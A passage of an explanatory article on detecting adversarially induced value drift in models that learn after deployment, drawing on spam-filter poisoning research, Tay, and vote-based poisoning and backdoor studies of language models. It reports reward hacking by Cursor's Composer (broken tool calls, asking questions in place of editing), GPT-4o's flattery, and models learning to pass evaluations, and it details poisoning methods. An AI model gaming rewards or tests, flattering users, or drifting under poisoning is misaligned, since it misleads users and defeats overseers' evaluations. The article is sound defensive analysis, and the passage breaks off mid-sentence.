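# Detecting adversarially induced value drift in models that learn after deployment

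## Models that keep learning, and what it means to shift their values

Continual learning means updating a machine-learning model from data gathered while it is in use, instead of freezing it at release. Spam filters and fraud detectors have worked this way for two decades, because spammers and fraudsters change their methods and a fixed model soon misses them. Some developers now do the same with language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Users' behaviour then becomes training data, so a user can try to change the model by supplying data or feedback chosen to alter what it learns, which security researchers call poisoning.

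Attackers can use poisoning for modest aims, such as getting one advertisement past a mail filter. Poisoning a language model could also change what it favours or avoids, for example whether it refuses dangerous requests or flatters users. Value drift is a lasting change of this kind. To detect it, an operator must distinguish it from the other changes that learning brings, most of which are welcome.

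### Why an evaluation expires

A developer usually trains a large language model, freezes its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), evaluates the frozen version and then deploys it. Conversations with users don't change the weights. The developer may collect feedback and train a successor, but that is a new version and gets its own evaluation. The freezing is easy to overlook, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), yet safety testing depends on it. An outside institute can learn something about what users will get by testing the model, because users get the same frozen version.

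Under continual learning, the deployed model is M only on the first day. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which has only limited ability to exploit software flaws when testers evaluate it. After release, its weights shift as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some of those users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and six months later CodeBot has learned a good deal about exploits. The original evaluation was done correctly, but the model it tested is no longer in use.

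*In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating the weights of released models, treats this loss of certification as the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of computing time. After release, a model accumulates a benchmark report, integration tests, a red-team review (in which people play the attacker to find harmful behaviour) and, increasingly, an external sign-off. Each of these applies to one particular set of weights.

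An old evaluation becomes less reliable the further updates can move the model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on language-model agents that learn, calls updates "unbounded" when the model can drift arbitrarily far from the tested version. The post expresses cautious optimism that testing before release will still be enough for agents whose updates are tightly bounded and written as readable text. Frozen releases are a little less fixed than the four-step cycle suggests, since providers also update models without changing their names, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

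The obvious remedy is to test more often, but this costs money and may make the tests less reliable. A system that learns from everything it encounters also learns from its evaluations, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that such a system could learn to pass them rather than to be safe.

### Three routes from users to behaviour

The slowest route is periodic retraining on user feedback. The developer gathers ratings and conversations over weeks or months, trains a new version offline, tests it and releases it. Each version stays fixed after release, so there is always a fixed model to examine, but users still influence what later versions learn. For example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

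Frequent weight updates shorten the same cycle to days or hours. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did this early with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor released new versions to users throughout the day and trained on which suggestions they accepted or rejected. According to Cursor, most other providers trained on static datasets or data from paid labelers and released a new model every few months.

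The third route is stored memory, which leaves the weights fixed. The system writes notes about past work, then reads them back into the prompt on later tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from deployment feedback in this way, with Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 as the underlying models.

Writers disagree about whether memory counts as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative excludes it, arguing that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* includes it. The wider usage seems better for detecting manipulation, because a note telling an agent to stop asking for approval changes its behavior as surely as a change to its weights would. Memory stored as text has the advantage that a person or a filter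 can read it. However, an agent can copy its files to other agents far more easily than its weights, and testers can hardly reproduce before release the months of connected experience that a deployed agent's memory will hold.

### Composer, retrained every five hours

The best-documented case of frequent weight updates in a commercial language model is Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In March 2026 the company described a method it calls real-time RL. RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model by making actions more likely when they earn reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle begins with billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, or saved version of the model. Software in the editor turns what users did into reward signals. Cursor then uses these signals to update all the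 weights and runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint. Each cycle takes about five hours.

The loop is fast so that feedback concerns nearly the same model that is being trained, which is when it is most useful. Older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a comparison on live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to persist in the codebase and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

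A model that produces a checkpoint every five hours could go through about 1,700 versions in a year. An outside review that took two weeks would be 67 versions out of date when it appeared.

Training twice changed Composer's behavior in ways Cursor did not want, with no attacker involved. Both were cases of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting a flaw in how the developer computes it. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns +1 and failure −1, and that an honest attempt at a task fails four times in five. The honest attempt then averages −0.6, while a broken call is discarded and incurs no penalty. Composer began to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor stopped this by counting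 such calls as negative examples.

The other episode was subtler. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could lose reward for a risky edit but not for a clarifying question. Composer learned to ask questions instead of editing. Some questions are desirable when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function limited them, and without intervention the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the problem, and they then changed the reward function.

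That second episode is close to value drift, since readiness to act or defer is a general tendency, not a coding skill. Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from live users also makes reward hacking easier to notice, because people trying to get work done complain, and each complaint serves as a bug report, whereas a simulated benchmark just records a higher score. The argument is fair for honest users, but complaints give no protection against people who use them to attack the model.

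Newer systems have not clearly adopted this approach. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, with hints inserted at the point where the model went wrong, but doesn't mention real-time RL. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026) and had renamed the editor Grok Build by December, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes curated data, examples regenerated by the previous Grok and reinforcement learning on set tasks, but doesn't mention learning from live users. Neither announcement rules out a fast loop running on top of the released model, but the public evidence for such loops in late 2026 comes only from one company's coding products and from research.

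Researchers are pushing for more learning after deployment. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, and that an operator who ignores the feedback a system already receives gives up performance indefinitely. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 14,000 logged conversations, using only the users' follow-up messages as feedback, with no ratings. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, without losing performance on the other tests.

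### What counts as value drift

A disposition is a stable tendency to act a certain way across many situations. Kaplan's examples are refusing dangerous requests, accepting correction or shutdown, and passing up chances to gain access or influence. Value drift is a lasting change in the dispositions that express what a model favours or avoids. "Favours" describes a pattern in behaviour and does not assume that the model wants anything.

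A disposition affects a model's behavior more broadly than a single wrong fact does. If poisoned data teaches a model the wrong opening date for a bridge, the model gets that answer wrong but otherwise behaves as before. Narrow training data can still have broad effects, however. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on subtly harmful medical advice and then asked them about other topics. The models became more likely to choose options that expanded their own resources and to comply with harmful requests, and both increases were far larger than after training on correct advice. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately to calibrate a measuring method, so the result shows that such spread is possible but is little evidence of how easily an outsider could cause it.

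Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model that gets worse at algebra this way has lost a skill, but its values have not changed. However, safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so a model can also lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests. That loss is value drift, whatever caused it.

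A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, also falls outside the definition if its effect ends with the conversation, leaving the weights unchanged. But in a system that learns, the conversation may enter a later training batch or a memory file, so a successful jailbreak can outlast the session. The practical test is whether the changed behaviour appears in later conversations about subjects the original one didn't cover.

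One case is hard to classify using these distinctions. CodeBot refuses a request for exploit code, and the user replies, "I'm a security professional, I need this for penetration testing." The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes what happens if the model learns from user satisfaction. Users who push back after a refusal are usually legitimate, so complying usually pleases someone who deserved an answer, and over thousands of exchanges the model comes to refuse less often.

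This is value drift by the definition above, although no one attacked the model. It may be an improvement if CodeBot was refusing too much. But suppose 98 of every 100 people who push back are honest. A model trained to satisfy them will learn to help all 100, and the other two will then need only one sentence to get help. They could also speed up the drift by opening more accounts and sending the same sentence from each, and their messages would look exactly like the honest ones.

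### How security researchers sort attacks

Computer security researchers had terms for this well before language models. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks on learning systems by three properties.

They classified attacks by what the attacker influences, what kind of failure results, and how specific the attack is. A causative attack, such as poisoning, alters the training data and so changes the model itself. In an exploratory attack, such as an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and looks for inputs it handles badly. In an integrity attack, hostile items pass as harmless, which for a filter means missed detections. An availability attack causes so many errors, typically false alarms on legitimate items, that people can no longer use the system. In a targeted attack, the attacker is concerned with particular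 items, such as one message they want delivered, while in an indiscriminate attack any failure of the right kind will do.

Much of this carries over. Someone who trains a model to answer requests about one particular poison is mounting a causative, targeted integrity attack. Someone who trains it to refuse nearly everything is attacking availability, and the operator may mistake the result for caution. These categories fit tendencies like flattery less well. "Missed detection" and "false alarm" assume that each item has a correct label, such as spam or not spam, but there is no such label for how warmly a model should praise a mediocre poem. An attacker could greatly change how warmly the model praises such work without producing a single answer that anyone would mark as an error.

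### The detection problem

An operator who lets a model keep learning wants it to change, so they can't treat every change as suspect, as they could with a frozen model. They have to distinguish the changes they wanted from those an adversary chose.

Measuring change is the easier part. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a simple statistic for two consecutive versions of a system:

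$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a human. The operator estimates $D$ on a fixed set of test requests. If CodeBot's old version refused 30 of 1,000 test requests that the new version answers, and the other outcomes are unchanged, $D$ is 0.03. The operator can then review those 30 requests. Under the framework, a nonzero $D$ is not in itself a failure, because the update may have improved the outcomes. $D$ also misses changes in the content of an answer when the outcome type stays the same, and it doesn't distinguish pushback from penetration testers from pushback from criminals.

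The learning rule is no better informed. In the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the model gives a response $y$ to a conversation $x$, and the user replies with a message $o$. The same model then reassesses each token $y_i$ of its response with the reply in view:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The numerator is the probability the model gives that token after seeing the reply, and the denominator is the probability without the reply. Training makes the token more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. If a user complains that an answer was too long, the filler words score low and become rarer. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the signal holds up well against irrelevant replies, but manipulative replies are relevant. They also show that, under idealized assumptions, the procedure amounts to maximizing the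 hidden reward function of whoever is interacting with the model, even if that person is an attacker.

Neither formula includes who wrote the messages or why. An operator can look for that information in account histories or the timing of the feedback, and can limit how much any one source counts. The operator also has to decide how the model should behave. If nobody at the company wrote down how often CodeBot should refuse a self-described penetration tester, even a perfect measurement of the shift would not show whether anything had gone wrong.

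## How spammers retrained the filters meant to stop them

The spam filters of the early 2000s were simple enough that a reader can calculate by hand how a single email changes them. This makes them a good example of how poisoning works.

The first filters relied on hand-written rules. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, reported that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam. Catching the last few percent was much harder, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. He did better by counting how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and using the counts to score new mail. This filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. Programmers call such filters Bayesian, after Bayes' rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

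Regular retraining lets a Bayesian filter keep up with spammers' tricks. When spammers misspell a word to get past a blocklist, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because almost nobody else writes it. But the filter can learn about new tricks only from recent mail, and spammers write much of that mail.

### How a filter scores a word

SpamBayes, a free filter that was popular in the 2000s, scores words by a method from Robinson's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003). It starts from the share of spam messages that contain a word and the share of legitimate messages that do:

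$$P(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ is the number of spam messages in the training data, and $N_S(w)$ is the number of those that contain the word $w$. $N_H$ and $N_H(w)$ are the same counts for legitimate mail, or ham. A word that appears only in spam gets 1, and a word that appears only in legitimate mail gets 0.

That is overconfident for rare words. If the filter has seen a word once, in a spam message, $P(w)$ is already 1. Robinson therefore pulls the score towards a neutral value:

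$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, $x$ is the score for a word the filter has never seen, and $s$ is the weight given to $x$. With Robinson's suggested starting values, $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the word seen once in spam scores 0.75.

SpamBayes scores a whole message by applying Fisher's method, a standard way of combining probabilities, twice to the message's most informative words. One result, $H$, is close to 0 when the message has many low-scoring words. The other, $S$, is close to 0 when it has many high-scoring words. The message score is $(1 + H - S)/2$. By default, SpamBayes treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. If a friend forwards a spam message to complain about it, the email contains strong evidence both ways, so its score is near 0.5.

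### Padding spam with innocent words

In the simplest attack, the spammer adds innocent words to a message to lower its spam score, without changing the training data. Graham expected this to be difficult because the most innocent words differ from person to person. Much of his mail mentioned the programming language Lisp and none of his spam did, so the word worked almost like a password for reaching him.

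Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, described a 2004 test in which he added random words to a short spam message. Only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. He had more success when he sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a remote image that showed him whether the message had arrived. He trained a second filter on the outcomes and found a small set of words that would get spam delivered. Mail programs can prevent this by not loading remote images.

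Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), found that an attacker could get spam past a filter even without such feedback. They trained a Bayesian filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then looked for words that are common in news articles and rare in public collections of spam. Adding about 112 of these words got half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed only 29 words, though finding them took about 62,000 tests.

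Padding spam with words found by testing the filter cut the amount it blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on how carefully the attacker chose the words. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filter on padded spam, it blocked about as much as it had before the attack. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective, but it also gives spammers some control over the next version of the filter.

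### The dictionary attack

A filter trained on spam padded with innocent words starts to treat those words as signs of spam. Graham-Cumming recounts that Stern, Mason and Shepherd used this effect in a 2004 attack, adding common English words to the spam in a filter's training data. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Graham-Cumming attacked a filter that trained on its own verdicts by sending it spam messages that each contained one made-up word, such as HLAHEJGE. Each message added to the spam in the training data, so the real spam words appeared in a smaller share of it and their scores fell. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat.

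Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that about a hundred messages were enough to ruin a filter. They considered an organisation that regularly retrains SpamBayes on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the filter always trained on the attack emails as spam. That label was correct, so checking the labels would not have helped.

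In their dictionary attack, each email contains an entire dictionary. One version used the 98,568 words of a spelling checker. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, and so included slang and common misspellings. After training on these emails, the filter treats each of these words as a stronger sign of spam, including words common in ordinary mail.

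Suppose, for example, that a company has trained SpamBayes on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. The word "tender" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. $P$ is therefore 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or 0.091, and the adjustment for rare words brings the score to 0.098. An attacker now adds 101 dictionary emails. The word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, $P$ rises to 0.675, and the score becomes 0.674. The same calculation for a more common word and a rarer one gives these results:

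| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| tender | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| turbine | 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

The common word's score hardly changes because the word has already appeared in so many legitimate messages, but the rare word's score moves from one end of the scale to the other. This hurts the company because rare words, such as product names, often distinguish its real mail from spam.

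Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of mail based on Enron's archives. When attack emails made up 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The spelling-checker version did less damage but still degraded the filter badly. Most people would gain nothing from using a filter this damaged. If they switch it off, they see all the spam, so a spammer can profit from an attack that only blocks legitimate mail.

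The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it counts messages and ignores their length. When the attack emails were 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail in the Usenet version, and 7 times as many in the spelling-checker version. An operator who only counted messages might have overlooked the attack, but could hardly have missed it after checking their length. Whether an attacker needs only a small percentage of the training data therefore depends on how the data is measured.

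### The focused attack

Nelson and colleagues also tried to block one particular email. They imagined a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid is likely to include, such as the competitor's name, its products and its employees. The filter trains on this spam, so when the bid arrives, it looks like spam too.

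Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and ran the attack separately on each, starting from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. The attacker sent 300 emails and had a fixed probability of guessing each word of the target correctly. When that probability was 30%, the filter changed its classification of 12 of the 20 targets (60%). (The researchers describe the 300 emails as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) With only 100 emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because training raises the scores of the guessed words a lot and lowers the scores of the others only slightly.

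Testing the filter on known legitimate mail would reveal the Usenet attack but could miss a focused one. Suppose the company sets aside 1,000 legitimate messages and tests each new version of the filter on them. After the Usenet attack, the filter gets about 360 of them wrong. After a focused attack, it may do as well as before, because the bid has not arrived yet and few other messages contain its distinctive words. Nelson and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to reject training messages based on how much each one changed the filter's accuracy. In a small test, this method caught every dictionary attack email but could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam.

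General accuracy is therefore a good way to detect a broad attack but a poor way to detect a targeted one, even if the test set is large. One more misclassified bid among 100,000 test messages would change the accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point, much less than it would normally vary between versions. To catch the targeted attack, the company would have to guess which messages someone might want to block and test those.

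### Suppressing election emails

*Reverse Bayesian poisoning* (Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, 2017) applied the same idea to Helios, an online voting system that emails each voter a link, an ID and a password. A voter who never sees this email can't vote, and Helios does nothing about people who don't vote. An attacker could therefore suppress votes by getting the email sent to the spam folder.

Each attack email had 115 words, the average length of a real Helios email, and alternated words from the Helios templates with words from typical spam. Jonker and colleagues trained a free Bayesian filter called Bogofilter on 11,000 messages from the Enron collection, then fed it 50 attack emails one at a time. After each one, they checked how it classified 12 genuine emails from four made-up elections. The genuine emails' spam scores rose sharply after a few attack emails and could pass 99%, Bogofilter's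 default threshold for spam. The size of the original training set affected the result, but even after training on the full collection, fewer than 50 attack emails were sometimes enough to push scores past the threshold.

A careful user makes the attack easier, because the emails look like junk and marking them as spam trains the filter on them. Bogofilter can also be set to train automatically on its own verdicts, so the user doesn't have to do anything. The user may then delete the attack emails, leaving no visible trace.

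The experiment shows that the attack is feasible, but not how often it would succeed. Jonker and colleagues tested one filter on its own, and many mail systems also check things like links and headers. They assumed that the victim marks every attack email as spam and that the attacker's guess at the wording is close. For an election to be at risk, voters would also have to overlook the missing invitation and not check their spam folders. That last assumption is reasonable, because people rarely look in the spam folder. Bursztein (2016), in *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users*, gives this as the reason Gmail would rather let some spam through than misfile good mail.

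Large mail services share a filter between many users, which could make the attack worse. An attacker could open an account, send the attack emails to it and mark them as spam, without contacting any voters. Jonker and colleagues did not try this on Gmail because real organisations hold elections with Helios, and the researchers would have had no adequate way to reverse the effect on other people's mail.

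### Fake votes at Hotmail and Gmail

When mail companies have described attacks on their own filters, the attackers mostly didn't bother with clever wording. They used the "not spam" button.

Hearn (2014), who spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team, explains in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* why the "not spam" button is worth attacking. Gmail gave each sender a reputation between 0 and 100, a moving average that combined the filter's verdicts with users' reports. The reports counted for much more, so that users could correct the filter's mistakes. Gmail also defined spam as whatever users reported as spam, which ended arguments with bulk mailers about the definition. But the system needed a great many users, so accounts had to be free, and spammers could open accounts and mark their own mail as "not spam", which Hearn says is "not a theoretical problem".

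Microsoft sued over such a scheme in 2010, alleging that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to identify spam as legitimate mail (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). According to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010), an associate of the main defendant had argued that the mail wasn't spam because many users had moved it from their junk folders to their inboxes. The defendant had apparently created those users' accounts for this purpose. A mail company that relies on users to define spam can answer this argument only by finding out who the users are.

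Fake users were cheap. Hearn puts the price of Hotmail accounts in 2014 at $10 per thousand, so a million would have cost about $10,000. Gmail accounts cost roughly ten times as much, after years of work to make bulk sign-ups difficult.

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found bots voting "not spam" from hijacked accounts, which let spammers keep using the same sending addresses for longer. By clustering the accounts, the researchers identified 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They report that this was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which looked for hijacked accounts that send spam. Their approach could work even if the filter's accuracy hadn't visibly changed, because it looked for signs of manipulation in the accounts.

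The best-known campaigns came later. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how far these attempts moved the filter or how much extra spam reached inboxes, so they are good evidence that attackers try this at scale but weak evidence that it works. The sample is also biased towards large campaigns, which Google could see because of their size. A few hundred "not spam" reports for one sender would have been much harder to notice.

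### Reporting the innocent

Attackers can also use feedback to get legitimate people or content punished. Bursztein calls this the weaponisation of feedback and lists several motives, including revenge, harming competitors and covering their tracks. In 2017, for example, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. Bursztein also found a post on a black-market forum that discussed how to use Google's systems against a competitor.

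Abuse reports about email have the same weakness. In *Abuse at scale*, a talk he gave while at Google, Hearn (2012) said that people frequently gamed the reporting mechanisms and that honest users also reported legitimate mail as spam. Google's abuse address received more than 40 reports a second, too many for staff to read, and their quality varied so much that they were useful only in aggregate. Hearn later mentioned competitors filing false reports against each other in Google's advertising system and warned that they could do the same to each other's mail, though he didn't document a case of this.

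Bursztein advises operators to assess whether reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence before imposing a penalty. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback arranged it, because attackers have often added fake likes to innocent people's content, either to hide their own among them or to get those people punished.

The reports from Hotmail and Gmail are eight to sixteen years old, but newer systems that rely on anonymous votes can have the same problem. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker could identify which model wrote an answer, with more than 95% accuracy, and then always vote for or against that model. In an offline simulation without bot protection, about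 a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. The researchers worked with the site's developers to add defences.

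## How outsiders can retrain a language model

Outsiders have more ways to influence a language model than a spam filter. A spam filter learns only whether each message is spam, while a language model can learn from conversations, ratings and anything else its developer adds to the training data. It is also harder to tell whether outsiders have succeeded with a language model. In the best-known case, a chatbot called Tay, this is still unclear ten years later.

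### What happened to Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on March 23, 2016. The bot imitated a 19-year-old American girl and was supposed to get better at conversation by talking to people. Within 16 hours it had posted racist and sexist messages, including one that denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline. Many commentators concluded that users had taught Tay to be racist. Microsoft encouraged this reading in its first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016): "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

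Much of the worst output had a simpler cause, a command that made Tay repeat any text a user typed after the words "repeat after me". The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and from posts on the message board 4chan. A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00, and for almost six hours its users baited the bot more or less at random, getting some funny replies but not visibly changing it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the repeat command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan.

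One blogger first wrote that Tay had absorbed phrases that users told it to repeat and reused them with other people, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none. The blogger had no access to Tay's code but suspected that the "repeat after me" command was a scripted rule that developers had forgotten to remove. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues the same and traces the rule to ALICE, an older open-source chatbot library. If they are right, the slurs Tay repeated on command did not reflect a change in its values.

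However, some of the offensive tweets were not prompted by the command. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes Tay calling Caitlyn Jenner a hero in one tweet and mocking her as not a real woman in another, with no request to repeat either phrase. Reason (2016) concluded that Tay drew on some users' remarks when it answered others, and quoted a developer as saying that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it. That is possible, but the offensive sentences could also have come from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay before the launch. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* adds that headlines about a "neo-Nazi" bot implied a more coherent ideology than Tay showed.

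Someone with access to the system could have asked the launch and shutdown versions of Tay the same neutral questions to settle whether users had changed what it learned. Outsiders had only tweets and screenshots, many of which the trolls had picked. Tay therefore shows that hostile users will organise within hours to make a chatbot say terrible things, but it is poor evidence that they can change what a chatbot learns.

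### What a thumbs-up does

Many modern chatbots give users a more direct way to affect training by letting them rate answers. Developers can use these ratings for preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people liked.

Each rating gives the developer a prompt $x$, the model's response $y$ and a verdict $f$, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. One common method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, averaged over all the ratings:

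$$L = 1 - \sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[\,r(x,y) - z_0\,]\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a fixed reference version. So $r$ is positive if training has made the response more likely. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ controls how sensitive the loss is to $r$, and $z_0$ is a baseline for how far the model has moved from the reference overall.

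For example, if $\beta$ is 1 and $z_0$ is 0, then $L$ is 1/2 before training, when $r$ is 0. If the user liked the response, doubling its probability lowers $L$ to 1/3. If the user disliked it, halving its probability does the same. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

Training on user votes changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so a vote on one answer also slightly affects answers to similar questions. Developers want this because nobody could rate an answer to every possible question, but it also lets someone who votes dishonestly affect answers that other people receive.

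There are some reasons to think the risk is small. A user can choose the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the response, so nobody can type a falsehood directly into the training data. One person's ratings are a tiny share of the total. Many researchers also thought that preference training mainly changes a model's tone and style rather than its knowledge.

### Planting claims with votes

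*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could get around these limits. Its hypothetical attacker has an ordinary account, writes prompts that lead the model to produce a chosen false claim some of the time, and then rates the false answers up and the true ones down. The model's answers have to vary for this to work, because a claim it never makes can't be rewarded, and rewarding one it always makes teaches it little.

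Hillel and colleagues first checked that models would cooperate. GPT-5 produced the attacker's text 43% of the time, and two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, did so 47% and 68% of the time. They then trained the open models, but not GPT-5, on simulated feedback. In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 examples came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preference data. These are the results for Zephyr:

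| What the attacker promoted | Picked from two options | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% before, 51% or 65% after | Rarely, even with far more poison |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Rarely, even with far more poison |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

For the invented animal, the higher figure comes from prompts that also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, barely changed, so an operator who checked only for a drop in ability would not have noticed the attack.

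The figures for the invented animal make the attack look more effective than it was, because a model that picks between two options at random chooses the false one half the time. At 51%, the attack had reduced a model that was nearly always right to guessing. The open-ended results are consistent with this. When Hillel and colleagues asked about the animal without offering options, the model still gave the answer it had given before the attack, even with as many as 2,000 of 5,000 examples poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

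The rule that users can't write the responses also helped protect the model. When Hillel and colleagues dropped it and put false answers directly into the training data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. The training method may matter too. They describe the effects under DPO as comparable to those under KTO, but the figures they give are 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

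The code experiment is more worrying. The attacker promoted programs that skip a check on whether a website is genuine, which lets a third party intercept the data. After training, 60% of the programs the model wrote had this flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of what it can already do than to teach it about a new animal. The model had presumably been trained on plenty of code that skips the check, so the votes only had to make it write such code more often.

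Flattery, caution and deference are more like the coding habit than the invented animal, because every chatbot already shows them to some degree. If the explanation is right, votes should shift dispositions more easily than they plant facts. Hillel and colleagues didn't test this. They used small open models and a handful of topics, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate.

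### Why more honest data may not help

A large provider may receive far more than 2,000 ratings, so an attacker with 200 ratings might seem harmless. This is a good argument for spam filters. In the earlier example of a company whose filter learned to distrust the word "tender", the word's score after the attack would have been 0.23 instead of 0.67 if the company had received ten times as much ordinary mail.

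The argument worked less well for Zephyr. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 clean ones, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They studied backdoors, which make a model behave normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. In their main experiment the trigger made the model produce gibberish. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on datasets whose size grew with the model. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, mostly on text from the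 web.)

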